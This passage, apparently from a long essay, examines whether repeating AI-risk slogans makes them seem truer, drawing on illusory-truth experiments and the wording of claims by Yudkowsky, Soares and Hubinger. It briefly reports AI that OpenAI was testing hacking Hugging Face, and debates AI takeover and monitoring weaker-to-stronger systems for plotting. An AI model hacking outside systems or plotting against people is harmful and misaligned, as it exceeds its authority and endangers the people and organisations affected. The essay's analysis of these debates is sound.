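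Suppose α is 2, and a listener initially thinks a statement is equally likely to be true or false. Each time the source picks the statement, the odds that it is true roughly double, so the probability rises from 50% to 67%, then 80%, then 89%. The gains shrink with each repetition, as they did in Hassan and Barber's experiments. If α is 1, repetition gives the listener no evidence, and if it is below 1, each repetition should make the listener more doubtful. If the source never made errors, hearing a statement once would prove it true, and hearing it again would add nothing.

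To test the prediction about unreliable sources, Orchinik and colleagues showed participants 16 news headlines and asked whether they would like, comment on or share them. One group saw 12 true headlines and the other saw only four. Both groups saw the same number of true and false headlines repeated. Participants then rated their belief in repeated and new headlines on a 100-point scale. The experiment had 4,947 participants, far more than most in this field. According to *The Not So Illusory Truth Effect*, repetition had a much smaller effect in the group that saw mostly false headlines. Most people in that group showed no effect, and some believed headlines less after repetition.

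A second study, with 2,484 participants, used statements by Donald Trump and Joe Biden. The best predictor of the effect was whether participants trusted the politician to tell the truth on important issues.

These results seem to conflict with those of Ye and colleagues, who found that the mix of true and false statements made no difference across the studies they combined. This may be because most studies used obscure trivia, and people who cannot tell which statements are false cannot notice that most of them are. News headlines are easier to judge. The model also fits some other evidence poorly. Orchinik and colleagues say it explains why repetition has a larger effect on implausible statements, but in the December 2025 experiment on knowledge, repetition had the least effect on the most implausible statements.

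Orchinik and colleagues acknowledge that repetition in a laboratory may differ from repetition in ordinary life. For slogans, the most important difference is that the source in their model chooses what to say afresh each time. When a truthful source could have said something else but repeats the same statement, the listener gains some new evidence. A campaigner who carries the same placard to every march is not deciding again what is true, so seeing the placard again does not provide that evidence.

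### Three sources and one source three times

Suppose a listener has a credence of 10% in a claim, meaning they think it has a 10% chance of being true. They then hear it from a source that is four times as likely to assert it if it is true as if it is false. For example, the source might assert it 80% of the time if true and 20% of the time if false.

A credence of 10% means odds of 1 to 9. Hearing the claim from the source multiplies the odds by 4, giving 4 to 9, or a credence of 4/13, about 31%. If a second source of the same quality has looked into the question independently, its assertion multiplies the odds by 4 again, and so does a third.

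| What the listener has heard | Odds that the claim is true | Credence |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 1 to 9 | 10% |
| One source, once | 4 to 9 | 31% |
| Two independent sources | 16 to 9 | 64% |
| Three independent sources | 64 to 9 | 88% |
| One source, three times, without checking again | 4 to 9 | 31% |

The last row follows from the same rule. Once the source has made up its mind, it is equally likely to repeat the claim whether or not the claim is true, so the second and third assertions multiply the odds by 1 and the credence should stay at 31%. A listener who treated all three assertions as independent reports would end up at 88%.

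Many real cases fall between these extremes. A scientist who repeats a warning after another year of research has had a chance to change her mind, so her repetition is some evidence for the claim. If she were 1.5 times as likely to repeat the warning when it was true as when it was false, the credence would rise from 31% to 40%. Three marchers who all rely on the same book add little evidence beyond the book itself, however sincerely they agree with it.

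### One voice mistaken for many

People often keep poor track of who said what, so one person repeating an opinion can make it seem more widely shared. Weaver, Garcia and colleagues (2007), in *Inferring the Popularity of an Opinion From Its Familiarity*, told 177 students about an invented focus group of New Jersey homeowners discussing whether to preserve open land. Some students read one comment in favour from a man named Jim, some read three comments from Jim, and others read the same three comments from three different men. The students then estimated the percentage of New Jersey homeowners who supported the idea. The average estimate was 57% after one comment, 66% after three comments from Jim and 72% after comments from three men.

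Jim's repetition might have suggested to the students that he was speaking for the group. To rule this out, Weaver and colleagues gave 305 people an email from a member of an invented Belgian political party. Some saw it once, while others saw three identical copies, as if the email program had duplicated it by accident. Estimated support for the member's opinion was 38% among those who saw one copy and 44% among those who saw three. The result was the same among the 271 people who correctly reported that the copies were identical and came from one person.

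Weaver and colleagues report that, on average, one person repeating an opinion three times had 90% of the influence of three people. This seems to be the ratio of the students' final estimates, which were 66% after one person's repetition and 72% after comments from three people. But both estimates include the 57% that students gave after a single comment. Measured as an increase over 57%, the repetition had about 59% of the effect of three people. The students gave real weight to the number of speakers, though less than they should have.

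People who already know a group's views are less likely to be misled by repetition when they estimate those views, at least for a while. Repetition did not affect students' estimates when the speaker was a Republican arguing for a more moderate policy on abortion, presumably because they already knew where the party stood. In a further experiment, Princeton students read comments in favour of opening professional schools, which most students there opposed. When they estimated support immediately, one student repeating himself had no more influence than one who spoke once. When they first spent about five minutes reading an unrelated article, their estimates on a scale from 1 to 7 were 4.37 after three comments from one student and 3.55 after one comment. The opinion apparently still felt familiar after the students had lost track of why.

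Pillai and Fazio found that the number of people sharing a claim affects judgments of truth even less when the claims appear in a busy feed. Participants saw 72 headlines, each beside a photograph of the person who had shared it. Some headlines appeared three times with the same person, and others appeared with three different people. In the experiment where the three people also used different wording, the average truth rating was 3.81 for headlines shared by one person and 3.82 for those shared by three, against 3.64 for new headlines. Participants estimated that 60% of social media users would believe a repeated headline, whether one person or three had shared it, and that 56% would believe a new one.

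These participants had some memory of the sources. On average, they recalled 1.8 people for headlines that one person had shared and 2.1 for headlines that three had shared, but this small difference did not affect their beliefs. Weaver's students had read the comments together, with names attached, which probably made the speakers easier to count. Someone who sees a slogan over several weeks is more like Pillai and Fazio's participants. However, the headlines were all true and were shared by strangers. Only 11.5% of participants suggested, without prompting, that these people shared the headlines because they believed them. Agreement among friends or recognised experts may well count for more.

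Repetition may influence people in two ways, by making a claim feel true and by making it seem popular, which people often treat as evidence. Dash, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The persuasive potential of AI-paraphrased information at scale*, looked for both effects using material from two real disinformation campaigns, one claiming that the 2020 US presidential election was stolen and the other that a powerful elite was exploiting the COVID-19 pandemic. They had an AI model paraphrase messages that the campaigns had posted repeatedly in identical words. Of 1,200 participants in an experiment, some read the identical messages, some read the paraphrases and others read unrelated posts.

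Compared with the unrelated posts, the paraphrases raised estimates of how many people agreed with the campaign's general story by 1.73 points. The identical copies raised them by 1.20 points, which was not statistically significant. The difference between the paraphrases and the copies was not significant either, so these results don't show that paraphrasing worked better. Neither kind of message had a significant overall effect on perceived truth, perhaps because most participants already thought the claims false. The paraphrases raised estimates of agreement more among people who knew less about the topic, which fits Weaver and colleagues' finding that prior knowledge of a group's opinion limits the influence of one person repeating an opinion.

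## What an AI risk slogan asserts

Repetition can make a slogan seem truer only if the slogan makes a claim that can be true, and many uses of language make no such claim. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Speech Acts* describes how philosophers in the mid-twentieth century began to study acts such as promising and apologising, which showed that people use words for much more than describing reality. AI risk slogans include demands, forecasts and reports, and repeating each kind commits a person to something different.

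| Kind of slogan | Example | What the speaker is committed to | Can it be true or false? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand | "Freeze AI now" | A freeze is possible and desirable | No, but the claims behind it can |
| Judgement of priority | Reducing extinction risk "should be a global priority" | The risk exists and deserves more attention | Philosophers disagree about "should" claims, but the risk either exists or does not |
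| Conditional prediction | "If anyone builds it, everyone dies" | Building superintelligence would kill everyone | Yes |
| Probability | "A 10 per cent chance" | The evidence supports roughly that figure | One outcome cannot settle it, but evidence can support it well or badly |
| Report | "The people building AI say it could kill us all" | They have said so | Yes, whether or not they are right |

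### Demands and what they take for granted

In linguistics, a presupposition is a claim that a sentence takes for granted. One test is whether the sentence still takes the claim for granted when it is negated. "Stop the AI race" and "Don't stop the AI race" both presuppose that there is a race. "Freeze AI now" presupposes that AI is advancing, and it makes little sense unless somebody has the power to halt that advance. A person who thinks no government could enforce a freeze can therefore object to the slogan while agreeing that AI is dangerous.

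The danger is not a presupposition in this strict sense. Glass (2025) explains in *Moderate versus extreme interpretations of political slogans* that someone who uses an imperative expresses a preference and implies that the action is desirable. The imperative does not give the reason. Irreplaceable's reasons for a freeze include lost jobs, damage to the climate and surveillance, as well as the danger that AI could kill everyone. Someone who chants "Freeze AI now" is therefore committed to the claim that there is a good reason for a freeze, but that reason need not be extinction.

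People can also accept a demand but dispute its timing. The philosopher Myisha Cherry, in *Value-Based Protest Slogans*, gives the example of "Freedom Now". Martin Luther King wrote his "Letter from a Birmingham Jail" to white clergymen who thought the civil rights movement was going too fast, and argued that the time for justice is always now. Someone who would support freezing AI only after a serious accident disagrees with "Freeze AI now" in the same way.

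In September 2024, Glass surveyed 451 Americans about three progressive slogans, including "Defund the police", to test how far people agree about what a demand means. Of the 405 whose answers she analysed for that slogan, 63% took it to mean moving some money from militarised policing to social services, and 37% took it to mean abolishing the police. Most of those who agreed with the slogan chose the milder meaning, while the harsher one was most common among those who strongly disagreed. The two sides were partly arguing about different proposals, though some supporters did want abolition. The survey cannot show whether people rejected the slogan because they read it harshly or read it harshly because they already disliked the movement.

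"Defund" is ambiguous partly because money can be cut by any amount. Glass compares it to saying that soup cooled, which could mean it became slightly less hot or completely cold. "Pace the frontier" also leaves the degree open, though Trazzi specified one by calling for "a full pacing". "Freeze" sounds more definite, but people can still disagree about whether it covers new models, new data centres or the use of existing systems.

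In *Political Slogans and Logic*, a study of the implicit presuppositions in Chinese political slogans, Xia (2009) argues that an effective slogan should be "rationally demonstrable". A demand can meet this standard only if the claims behind it can be demonstrated. A campaigner calling for a freeze, for example, would have to be able to show that it is possible and would do more good than harm.

### Priorities, values and loyalty to a group

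The 2023 extinction statement is worded as a judgement about what the world should do. It also presupposes that AI poses a risk of extinction, since reducing a risk that does not exist would make no sense.

The philosopher Ian Olasov examines a similar kind of judgement in Slate's *How Did “All Lives Matter” Come to Oppose “Black Lives Matter”?* (2016). To say that something matters can mean that people ought to care about it or that they already do. Supporters of Black Lives Matter say people ought to care about black lives because they think too few people do. Likewise, the signatories of the extinction statement presumably said the risk "should be" a priority because they thought it was not yet enough of one. An opponent could agree that the risk deserves attention but think it already gets plenty.

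Olasov also argues that a moral slogan does more than a plain sentence with roughly the same meaning. Someone who says "Meat is murder" expresses solidarity with the vegetarian movement and appeals to its moral authority, while someone who says "It's morally wrong to eat meat" does neither. Using the slogan also suggests who could justify the claim if it were challenged. Similarly, a marcher whose placard reads "If anyone builds it, everyone dies" can refer doubters to a book. That might help explain why someone who disagreed with the book could still pledge to join the march named after it.

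Cherry thinks philosophers pay too much attention to whether outsiders understand a slogan. Anything said in two or three words risks being misunderstood. She is writing about slogans that affirm the worth of an oppressed group, such as "Black Is Beautiful", which she argues serve the people who use them by comforting, inspiring and uniting them. The sign "Humans Are Irreplaceable", in a photograph on Irreplaceable's page, comes close to this kind of slogan. Her argument applies less well to warnings of extinction, which fail if they reach only people who already believe them.

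Some slogans are not meant to be strictly true yet. Prospect's *The philosophical flaw in saying all lives matter* gives the example of "girls can do anything", which people say in a sexist society hoping to make it true. Someone who warns of extinction hopes instead that it will never happen, but the warning still depends on the danger being real now.

### The title and the full sentence

"If anyone builds it, everyone dies" is a conditional, so it does not predict that anyone will die. A person can accept it and still think extinction unlikely, as long as they expect nobody to build superintelligence.

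Yudkowsky and Soares make a narrower claim inside the book than in its title. Kraus (2025) quotes it in full in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, a review for the law and security site Lawfare. They write that everyone on Earth will die if somebody builds a superintelligence "using anything remotely like current techniques" and with anything like the present understanding of AI. The book's title leaves out both conditions. If researchers spent fifty years learning how to give AI reliable goals and then built a superintelligence that harmed nobody, the title would be false, but the full claim could still be true.

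The title alone seems to support never building superintelligence, while the full sentence supports waiting until people know how to do it safely. The authors' proposal matches the full sentence. According to Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander's blog, they want to ban research that makes AI more capable and restart it only in some distant future when the prospects look better.

The limits also make the claim harder to refute. If a superintelligence turned out to be harmless, a defender could reply that its makers' methods were not "remotely like" those of 2025, and the book's wording gives no clear way to decide whether they were. Until someone builds a superintelligence, critics can only dispute the reasoning behind the claim.

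Yudkowsky and Soares mean the other half of the title, "Everyone Dies," literally, not as shorthand for mass unemployment or social collapse. Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You* quotes them: "We do not mean that as hyperbole."

### Overconfidence or plain speaking

Engineers build an AI by adjusting billions of numbers until it performs well, but they cannot read its goals from those numbers. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to evolution, which favoured people who survived and reproduced but produced people who crave ice cream. They expect training to give a superintelligence similarly unintended goals, and they think it would easily win a conflict with humanity.

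Kraus takes the danger seriously but thinks Yudkowsky and Soares leave three questions open: how hard it is to give AI the intended goals, whether an AI with the wrong goals could defeat humanity, and what will happen before anyone builds a superintelligence. He points out that evolution had no engineers who could pause it and run tests. He adds that simpler AI models might watch more powerful ones for signs of plotting, and that AI systems might help researchers work out how to give AI the intended goals. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that any AI clever enough to solve that problem would be too dangerous to trust, and that tests on an AI too weak to kill everyone reveal little about one that could. Kraus answers that this assumes a sudden jump from harmless systems to deadly ones, which is far from certain.

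Small doubts about each step of an argument can add up to a large doubt about its conclusion. Suppose a reader is 90% sure that the first superintelligence would have the wrong goals, 90% sure that it would then be able to kill everyone, and 90% sure that it would then do so. The chance that everyone dies is then 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 73%. That is alarming, but someone who believed it would not normally say flatly that everyone dies. This objection applies less to Yudkowsky and Soares, who would put each step much closer to certainty.

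Some of Kraus's doubts do not count against the title's claim. If an early disaster frightened governments into an effective treaty, nobody would build a superintelligence, which would not contradict the conditional. Steady improvement in safety methods would count against the claim, because then somebody might build a superintelligence and everyone might live.

Reason's much more hostile review objects that Yudkowsky and Soares define intelligence as predicting the world and steering it, which makes any sufficiently intelligent system dangerous by definition. Google Maps can predict a journey time without driving the car. This is a fair warning against settling the matter by definition, but the review's further claim that language models have "no ability to act in the world" looks weak after July 2026, when AI that OpenAI was testing hacked the company Hugging Face.

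The defence of the title is that people should say what they believe. Alexander says he asked the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky and Soares work, why he should fund it over other safety groups, and the answer was "moral clarity". He writes that the institute thinks the public is tired of carefully tested messages and might act if somebody stated the case without hedging. He calls the institute cagey about its own estimate of the risk, which he guesses is between 95% and 99%. Kraus reports that Yudkowsky was more forthcoming with the New York Times columnist Kevin Roose, telling him that he, Roose, had a 99.5% chance of being killed by AI. Kraus calls that level of confidence premature.

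If Yudkowsky and Soares are that sure, the title is a sincere statement of their view. People often leave out small doubts, and nobody calls it a lie to say "the train leaves at nine" when trains are occasionally cancelled. A softer title might even have misled readers about how worried they are. But a sincere claim still needs evidence to justify it. Someone who reads only the title also can't tell that many people who work on AI safety disagree. Alexander puts the chance of catastrophe below 25%, and describes most people in the field as seeing some chance of it, perhaps 5, 15 or 30%. He thinks his side's caution is honest too, because both sides are saying what they believe.

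### How "more than 10%" becomes "10%"

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and accused AI companies of gambling with people's lives. Hubinger, his colleague, replied publicly that he and others really did believe AI could kill all humans. He added, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade." International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits* reports that he later described the risk from current models as "low". He was worried about superintelligence arising from AI systems that improve themselves.

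Hubinger's estimate was a personal one, gave a minimum chance over ten years, and mainly concerned systems that do not exist yet. CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* kept the minimum in its headline and gave the ten years in its opening sentence. Financial Express' *‘AI could kill all humans’* stressed that the figure was not Anthropic's official estimate. But Maxwell (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’*, omitted "personally" and "more than" from the headline. Her summary mentioned that Hubinger thought current risks were low, but it described the 10% as the chance "without proper safeguards", a condition missing from his post.

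Leaving out "more than" makes the estimate sound lower than it might be. Olasov gives the example of two friends working out how much cash they have. If one says "I have $10", the other will assume the speaker has only $10, although someone with $50 also has $10. Philosophers call this an implicature, something a speaker suggests without saying. A "10% chance" similarly suggests about 10% and no more, whereas Hubinger's wording is compatible with 15% or 40%.

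Leaving out "personally" makes one person's credence sound like a measurement. "He thinks the chance is above 10%" is true if he really thinks so, but "There is a 10% chance" sounds as if somebody had counted past cases. A protester in London that autumn spoke of "a 10 per cent chance" as a fact. The protester may not have got the figure from Hubinger, since other people had offered similar ones.

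Hubinger's estimate also allows for the possibility that nobody builds a superintelligence within ten years, while the book's title concerns only what happens if somebody does. If we assume for simplicity that superintelligence is the only way AI could kill everyone, a person who sees a 20% chance of superintelligence within the decade, and a 50% chance that it would kill everyone, arrives at 10%. A person who thinks superintelligence has only a little over a 10% chance of arriving in that time but would almost certainly kill everyone also arrives at 10%, and agrees with Yudkowsky and Soares about the title. A placard with the 10% figure and a placard with the book's title might therefore express the same view.

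### Reports of what AI developers believe

The slogan "The people building AI say it could kill us all" is true if the people building AI have said so. Someone could repeat it while thinking the developers are wrong. The word "could" also means only that the disaster is possible, so a researcher who put the chance at 1% might agree with the slogan.

Who counts as "the people building AI" is less clear. Glass points out that a plural can allow exceptions. "Birds fly" is true even though penguins don't. The slogan can likewise be true without every developer agreeing, but a listener can't tell from it whether nearly all of them agree or only an outspoken few. Irreplaceable says that the developers' "own words" appear above the slogan on its page, but two of the seven people it quotes there are US senators, Chris Murphy and Bernie Sanders.

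Coxon made a stronger claim, that developers "earnestly believe" AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. This is harder to check than a claim about what they say. Coxon wrote that the fear was "not a marketing stunt" and that he hears senior people express it in private, but that they tone it down for the press. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team at Anthropic, added that more senior employees are generally more worried. But Wendy Hall, a computer scientist who advises the United Nations, told the BBC that some of the messaging could be "PR and marketing", since both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public. If so, some public statements may overstate developers' fear.

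Campaigners who repeat this slogan want listeners to infer that the danger is real, as well as to learn what developers say. That inference is reasonable to the extent that developers know more than other people and have no motive to exaggerate. But like the listeners in Begg's experiment who lost track of which voice had said what, someone who hears the slogan often could remember that AI could kill us all and forget that this was a report of what developers say.

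### Experiments on repeated opinions

Most experiments on the illusory truth effect use factual statements, but a few have used opinions, which resemble slogans about what people should do. For opinions, researchers usually cite Arkes, Hackett and Boehm (1989), who tested social and political opinions such as "Competition in schools is not good for young children" and concluded that repetition made opinions seem truer, as it did factual statements.

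Riesthuis and Woods (2023) point out in *That's just like, your opinion, man* that the relevant test in the 1989 study fell just short of statistical significance and that the study did not test opinions separately. Even so, about 55 articles cite it as evidence that the illusory truth effect applies to opinions. Riesthuis and Woods ran three new experiments with 552 Americans in total. Participants first read statements, then played Tetris for five minutes, and then gave ratings from 1 (not truthful) to 7 (very truthful).

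In the first experiment, participants labelled each statement as a fact or an opinion when they first read it. Some of the opinions were reworked trivia, such as "The refrigerator was the greatest invention of the 1700s". Repetition raised the average rating of false factual statements from 3.84 to 4.33, but opinions averaged 3.93 when repeated and 3.99 when new, which was not a significant difference. Repeated opinions that participants had correctly labelled as opinions averaged 3.78, significantly below the rating for new opinions.

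The second experiment added political opinions, such as the claim that the death penalty is one of the best deterrents for violent crime. Repetition again had no significant effect on them, and the averages were 4.18 for repeated statements and 4.14 for new ones. In the third experiment, participants sorted the same kinds of statements by topic and did not have to think about whether they were opinions. Repetition then raised the average for political opinions from 4.71 to 4.83, and the averages for other opinions and for true facts also rose by 0.12 points.

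These results suggest that repetition can make an opinion seem truer, but noticing it is an opinion may prevent this. The evidence is weakened by the small effect in the third experiment and by the researchers' decision not to rotate the lists. The lack of rotation matters less for the political opinions, since the repeated and new sets had nearly identical ratings in a pilot study. The researchers also compared the labelling and sorting tasks across separate experiments, and did not randomly assign people to one task or the other.

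Riesthuis and Woods asked whether opinions were truthful, and acknowledge that repetition might instead change how far people agree with them. This limitation is especially important for demands such as "Freeze AI now", which nobody can sensibly rate for truth. A person might come to support a freeze more after hearing the slogan many times, but these experiments did not measure that. The book title "If anyone builds it, everyone dies" is easier to compare with their materials. The researchers distinguished opinions from facts partly by words such as "best" and "should". The title contains neither word, so someone sorting statements by their wording would probably put it with the facts, even though it is a disputed forecast.

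## Whether the effect carries over to AI risk campaigns

No published experiment seems to have repeated a claim about AI catastrophe to people and then asked them how true it was. *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?* (2026) studies repetition and AI, but its subjects are language models in simulated social media. Judging whether repetition makes a slogan such as "If anyone builds it, everyone dies" seem truer therefore requires reasoning from experiments on other material.

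We have some reason to expect the effect to carry over to AI risk campaigns, since it has turned up almost wherever researchers have looked. *A psychometrics of individual differences in the truth effect* lists rumours, fake news, product claims and health information among the examples. But Koch (2017), in *A repetition-frequency-model of persuasive communication*, complains that researchers who study persuasion mostly show people a message once and assume that repeated exposure would work the same way. Slogans also differ from trivia in ways that could weaken the effect, because many people have already made up their minds about AI and can see that someone holding a placard is trying to persuade them.

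### Claims that people already reject

*Repetition increases belief in climate-skeptical claims, even for climate science endorsers* (Jiang, Schwarz and colleagues, 2024) tested whether repetition increases belief in claims that conflict with people's convictions. The researchers first asked Americans recruited online about their attitudes to climate science, which should have reminded them of their own views. Participants then read a series of claims for eight seconds each, some typical of climate scientists, some typical of climate sceptics, and the rest about the weather. After 15 minutes of unrelated tasks, they rated the truth of both old and new claims on a six-point scale, coded from 1 ("definitely false") to 6 ("definitely true").

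The main analysis included only people who accepted climate science, 47 in the first experiment and 110 in the second. Repetition raised their average rating of sceptical claims from 2.88 to 3.37 in the first experiment and from 3.18 to 3.78 in the second. Ratings of claims typical of scientists rose by 0.75 and 0.86 points, which was not significantly more. The effect also appeared among the 36 people most worried about climate change, whose ratings of sceptical claims rose from 2.97 to 3.50. Repetition evidently makes a claim seem truer even to people who disagree with it, so someone who doubts that AI could cause extinction may find the idea slightly more believable on hearing it again.

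The average ratings of the repeated sceptical claims stayed close to 3.5, the middle of the scale. Repetition only moved people from leaning towards "false" to being roughly undecided. The samples were also small, partly because the researchers excluded many people who had looked up the answers or failed a question meant to catch automated accounts. In the second experiment, each person rated only four sceptical claims.

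The researchers introduced the claims as trivia, so participants had little reason to feel their views were under attack. Jiang and colleagues suggest that repetition might have less influence when claims are presented more confrontationally. Stop AI's chant "Stop AI or We're All Gonna Die" is confrontational, at least to AI company employees who hear it from their office.

A claim's initial plausibility may matter more than its subject. An earlier study found that repetition had about four times as much effect on trivia as on conspiracy theories, but its participants also found the conspiracy theories less plausible to begin with. Bowes and Fazio (2026), in *Does repetition increase perceived truth equally for conspiracy and trivia statements?*, therefore matched each conspiracy theory with an equally implausible piece of false trivia. For example, they paired a claim that Wall Street bankers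 secretly orchestrated the 2007–2008 financial crisis with a false claim about the founder of the American Red Cross. Among 296 Americans, repetition raised the average rating of conspiracy theories from 2.83 to 2.91, and of trivia from 2.80 to 2.95. The difference between these gains was not significant in the main analysis but just reached significance in a second one.

A warning about AI is not a conspiracy theory, but it can sound as far-fetched to someone hearing it for the first time. The London marcher who called it "very science fiction" recognised this. The likely size of the effect is uncertain because the two studies differ widely. Both used a six-point scale, but the sceptical climate claims gained at least six times as many points from repetition as the conspiracy theories did, and the reason for the difference is not clear.

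### Persuaders, headlines and snap judgements

People might discount a repeated claim if they knew it came from someone with a motive to persuade them. Bell, Nadarevic and colleagues (2025) tested this in *The illusory-truth effect and its absence under accuracy-focused processing are robust* with statements about products with invented brand names. They labelled some statements as advertising and others as scientific findings, and gave no source for the rest. The 527 participants read 60 statements, did ten simple sums and then rated the truth of those 60 and 60 new ones. Most of the statements in the first list were advertising for half the participants and scientific for the other half.

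Repeated statements seemed truer than new ones to both groups, and the proportion of advertising made no difference. Repeated statements that had carried an advertising label seemed slightly less true than other repeated statements, but the difference fell just short of significance. So people who know that a line comes from a campaign may still find it more believable because they have encountered it before. The comparison is imperfect because few people care whether an imaginary supplement reduces tiredness, while a slogan about human extinction is likely to provoke a reaction.

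Judging whether a claim is true on first reading could protect people from the effect. In a second experiment with 519 new participants, Bell and colleagues asked people to judge truth at the first reading as well as at the end, and the effect of repetition disappeared. Ye and colleagues found a similar pattern across many studies. The average effect was g = 0.47 when people only read or listened to the statements at first, but 0.10, with a confidence interval that included zero, when they judged whether the statements were true.

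Few people question whether the California condor is the largest bird of prey, but it is hard to read "everyone dies" without agreeing or disagreeing. Someone who sees the book's title and thinks "surely not" has done much the same as the participants in Bell's second experiment. The protection may not last. Bell and colleagues cite an experiment in which the effect returned when the test came a week later, and Ye and colleagues put the limit at about two days. Someone who rejected the title could therefore still find it plausible a month later.

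Many people first meet AI risk slogans in the news, where repetition seems to have a smaller effect. Ye and colleagues found an average effect of 0.17 for headlines (95% confidence interval 0.01 to 0.34), against 0.41 for standard statements. At these sizes, a randomly drawn truth rating of a repeated headline has about a 55% chance of being higher than one of a new headline, compared with 61% for standard statements. Ye and colleagues suggest the effect may be smaller for headlines because the format of social media posts makes readers more cautious, and because researchers did not always choose headlines whose truth was uncertain.

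On the other hand, the average for opinions and marketing claims was 0.47, though that is based on 12 effect sizes and the interval is 0.20 to 0.73. Slogans are hard to assign to one category. "If anyone builds it, everyone dies" is a headline when a newspaper prints it above a story, but closer to a marketing claim on a book cover.

Distraction and rebuttals, both common in ordinary life, probably also reduce the effect. *An ongoing secondary task can reduce the illusory truth effect* reports that people who are doing something else may be less susceptible. Someone who glances at a placard while crossing the road is similarly distracted. Slogans also often arrive with a rebuttal. Ye and colleagues found that when researchers told participants after the initial exposure that a statement was false, participants later rated it as much less true than new statements. A critic quoted in a news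 story has less authority than a researcher who knows the answer, but may have some of the same effect.

### Slogans on election posters

In the meta-analysis, 361 of the 366 effect sizes came from experiments in which the same person rated repeated and new statements side by side. This could exaggerate the illusory truth effect, because people seem to notice that a statement is easy to process mainly when others are harder. In *Wiederholung und Wahrheit* ("Repetition and Truth", 2011), Koch and Zerback cited experiments in which ease of reading affected judgements of truth only when some statements were easier to read than others. A passer-by who sees a familiar placard is not comparing it with unfamiliar ones, so the effect may be weaker for campaign slogans.

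Researchers can avoid this problem by comparing separate groups, one that has seen the statement before and one that has not. Ye and colleagues had only five effect sizes of this kind, with an average of 0.17 and a confidence interval from −0.28 to 0.61. That interval is compatible with no effect, an effect larger than the overall average of 0.37, or repetition making statements seem less true.

Koch and Zerback's own experiment is the closest to a test of a campaign, because it compared separate groups and used slogans like those of an election campaign. They showed 745 Germans what they said were Swiss election posters and asked for opinions on the colours. Each poster had a photograph of an obscure politician, the logo of the Swiss Social Democrats and a short boast, such as "Bildungschancen verbessert" (educational opportunities improved). One group never saw that slogan, and the others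 saw it once, three times or six times within a few minutes, along with five other slogans. Everyone then rated how credible it was that the party had improved educational opportunities.

Repetition had no effect on people who said they knew nothing about Swiss politics. Among the roughly 160 who claimed at least a little knowledge, credibility rose up to three showings and fell back at six. Koch and Zerback argue that people remember a new claim better when they can attach it to something they already know, and are then more likely to think they have heard it elsewhere. The result also fits the referential account, since repetition has nothing to strengthen in a person with no associations to link. It does not contradict the evidence that firm knowledge protects people, because someone can know a little about Swiss parties without knowing whether the boast was true. If the same holds for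 AI, slogans should have most influence on people who have picked up a few facts about it. But the finding needs repeating, because each group had only about 40 people who claimed any knowledge of Swiss politics.

*Effects of Message Repetition and Negativity on Credibility Judgments and Political Attitudes* (Ernst, Kühne and Wirth, 2017) reports a similar experiment in which 205 people saw posters for an invented Swiss vote on gene technology. Every poster claimed that 90 genetically engineered drugs help against 153 diseases. Half the participants saw a neutral version that promoted research, and the other half saw one that attacked the Green Party and pictured a woman in a wheelchair, covering her face. The table shows how credible people found the claim, on a scale from 1 to 7.

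| Type of poster | Seen once | Seen three times | Seen six times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 3.53 | 4.22 | 4.55 |
| Attacking | 3.93 | 4.50 | 3.85 |

Overall, people rated the claim as more credible after three showings than after one. With further showings, ratings for the neutral poster stayed about the same or rose slightly, while ratings for the attacking poster fell. The fall was significant in the main analysis but not in a stricter comparison of the averages. With about 33 people in each group, the experiment could reliably detect only differences of about 0.7 standard deviations or more, which is much larger than most effects of repetition.

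Ernst and colleagues think that people pay more attention to negative messages and so realise sooner that someone is trying to persuade them. A frightening slogan such as "AI Will Kill Us All" also attracts attention, so the same might be true of it. But their negative poster attacked a rival party, and people may react differently to an attack than to a warning. "Stop the AI race", shouted outside the offices of the companies in that race, is partly an attack and partly a warning.

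### When repetition wears out

Advertisers say a message "wears out" when repeating it stops helping or starts to do harm. In the microcredit interview experiment that Koch and Zerback (2013) reported in *Helpful or Harmful?*, repetition did harm by causing reactance, an urge to resist when one feels pressed to believe something.

Timing also seems to matter. Ernst and colleagues describe an experiment by Fernandes in which people watched a television programme containing negative political adverts. When the adverts came close together, opinions of the candidate who paid for them improved up to three showings but had fallen by five. When the same adverts were spread over three commercial breaks, opinions improved with each showing. Most people come across AI risk slogans over weeks, which resembles the second arrangement. A march is more like the first, since bystanders may hear the same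 chant dozens of times in ten minutes.

Crowding alone does not explain wear-out, however. Hassan and Barber showed statements up to 27 times in one session, and a week later the statements were no less believable, perhaps because they were trivia and aroused no suspicion. The four experiments in *Repeating Statements Increases Source Credibility* (2025) suggest that repetition makes a source more credible, the opposite of what Koch and Zerback found. Both results could be right if audiences trust a familiar source until they suspect its motives. If so, wear-out is most likely among people who already distrust the campaigners.

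Repetition might also harm a campaign by weakening people's moral reaction. In *The illusory truth effect*, a review of the research, Udry and Barber (2024) report that repetition makes an act seem less unethical. Someone who has heard many times that AI companies are gambling with human lives might therefore be readier to believe it but less shocked by it. Udry and Barber also report that people are more willing to share news headlines they have seen before, which would help a slogan to spread.

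### Arguments, incidents and repetition

People who hear a slogan often hear other things as well, such as arguments for it, which makes it hard to tell how much repetition contributes. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a survey of the audience at a Harvard event in March 2026 about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Soares, who co-wrote the book, spoke for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, for instance that AI trained on human writing may be better placed to understand human values. The audience then had about 13 minutes for questions.

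Of roughly 180 people present, 89 completed the same anonymous survey before and after. They estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, if companies kept developing it largely unimpeded. The median estimate rose from 50% to 70%, but this exaggerates the shift, because people chose from seven ranges and the median moved up by one, from "40–60%" to "60–80%". The average, calculated from the middle of each range, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Twenty-nine people raised their estimates, six lowered them and 54 left them unchanged.

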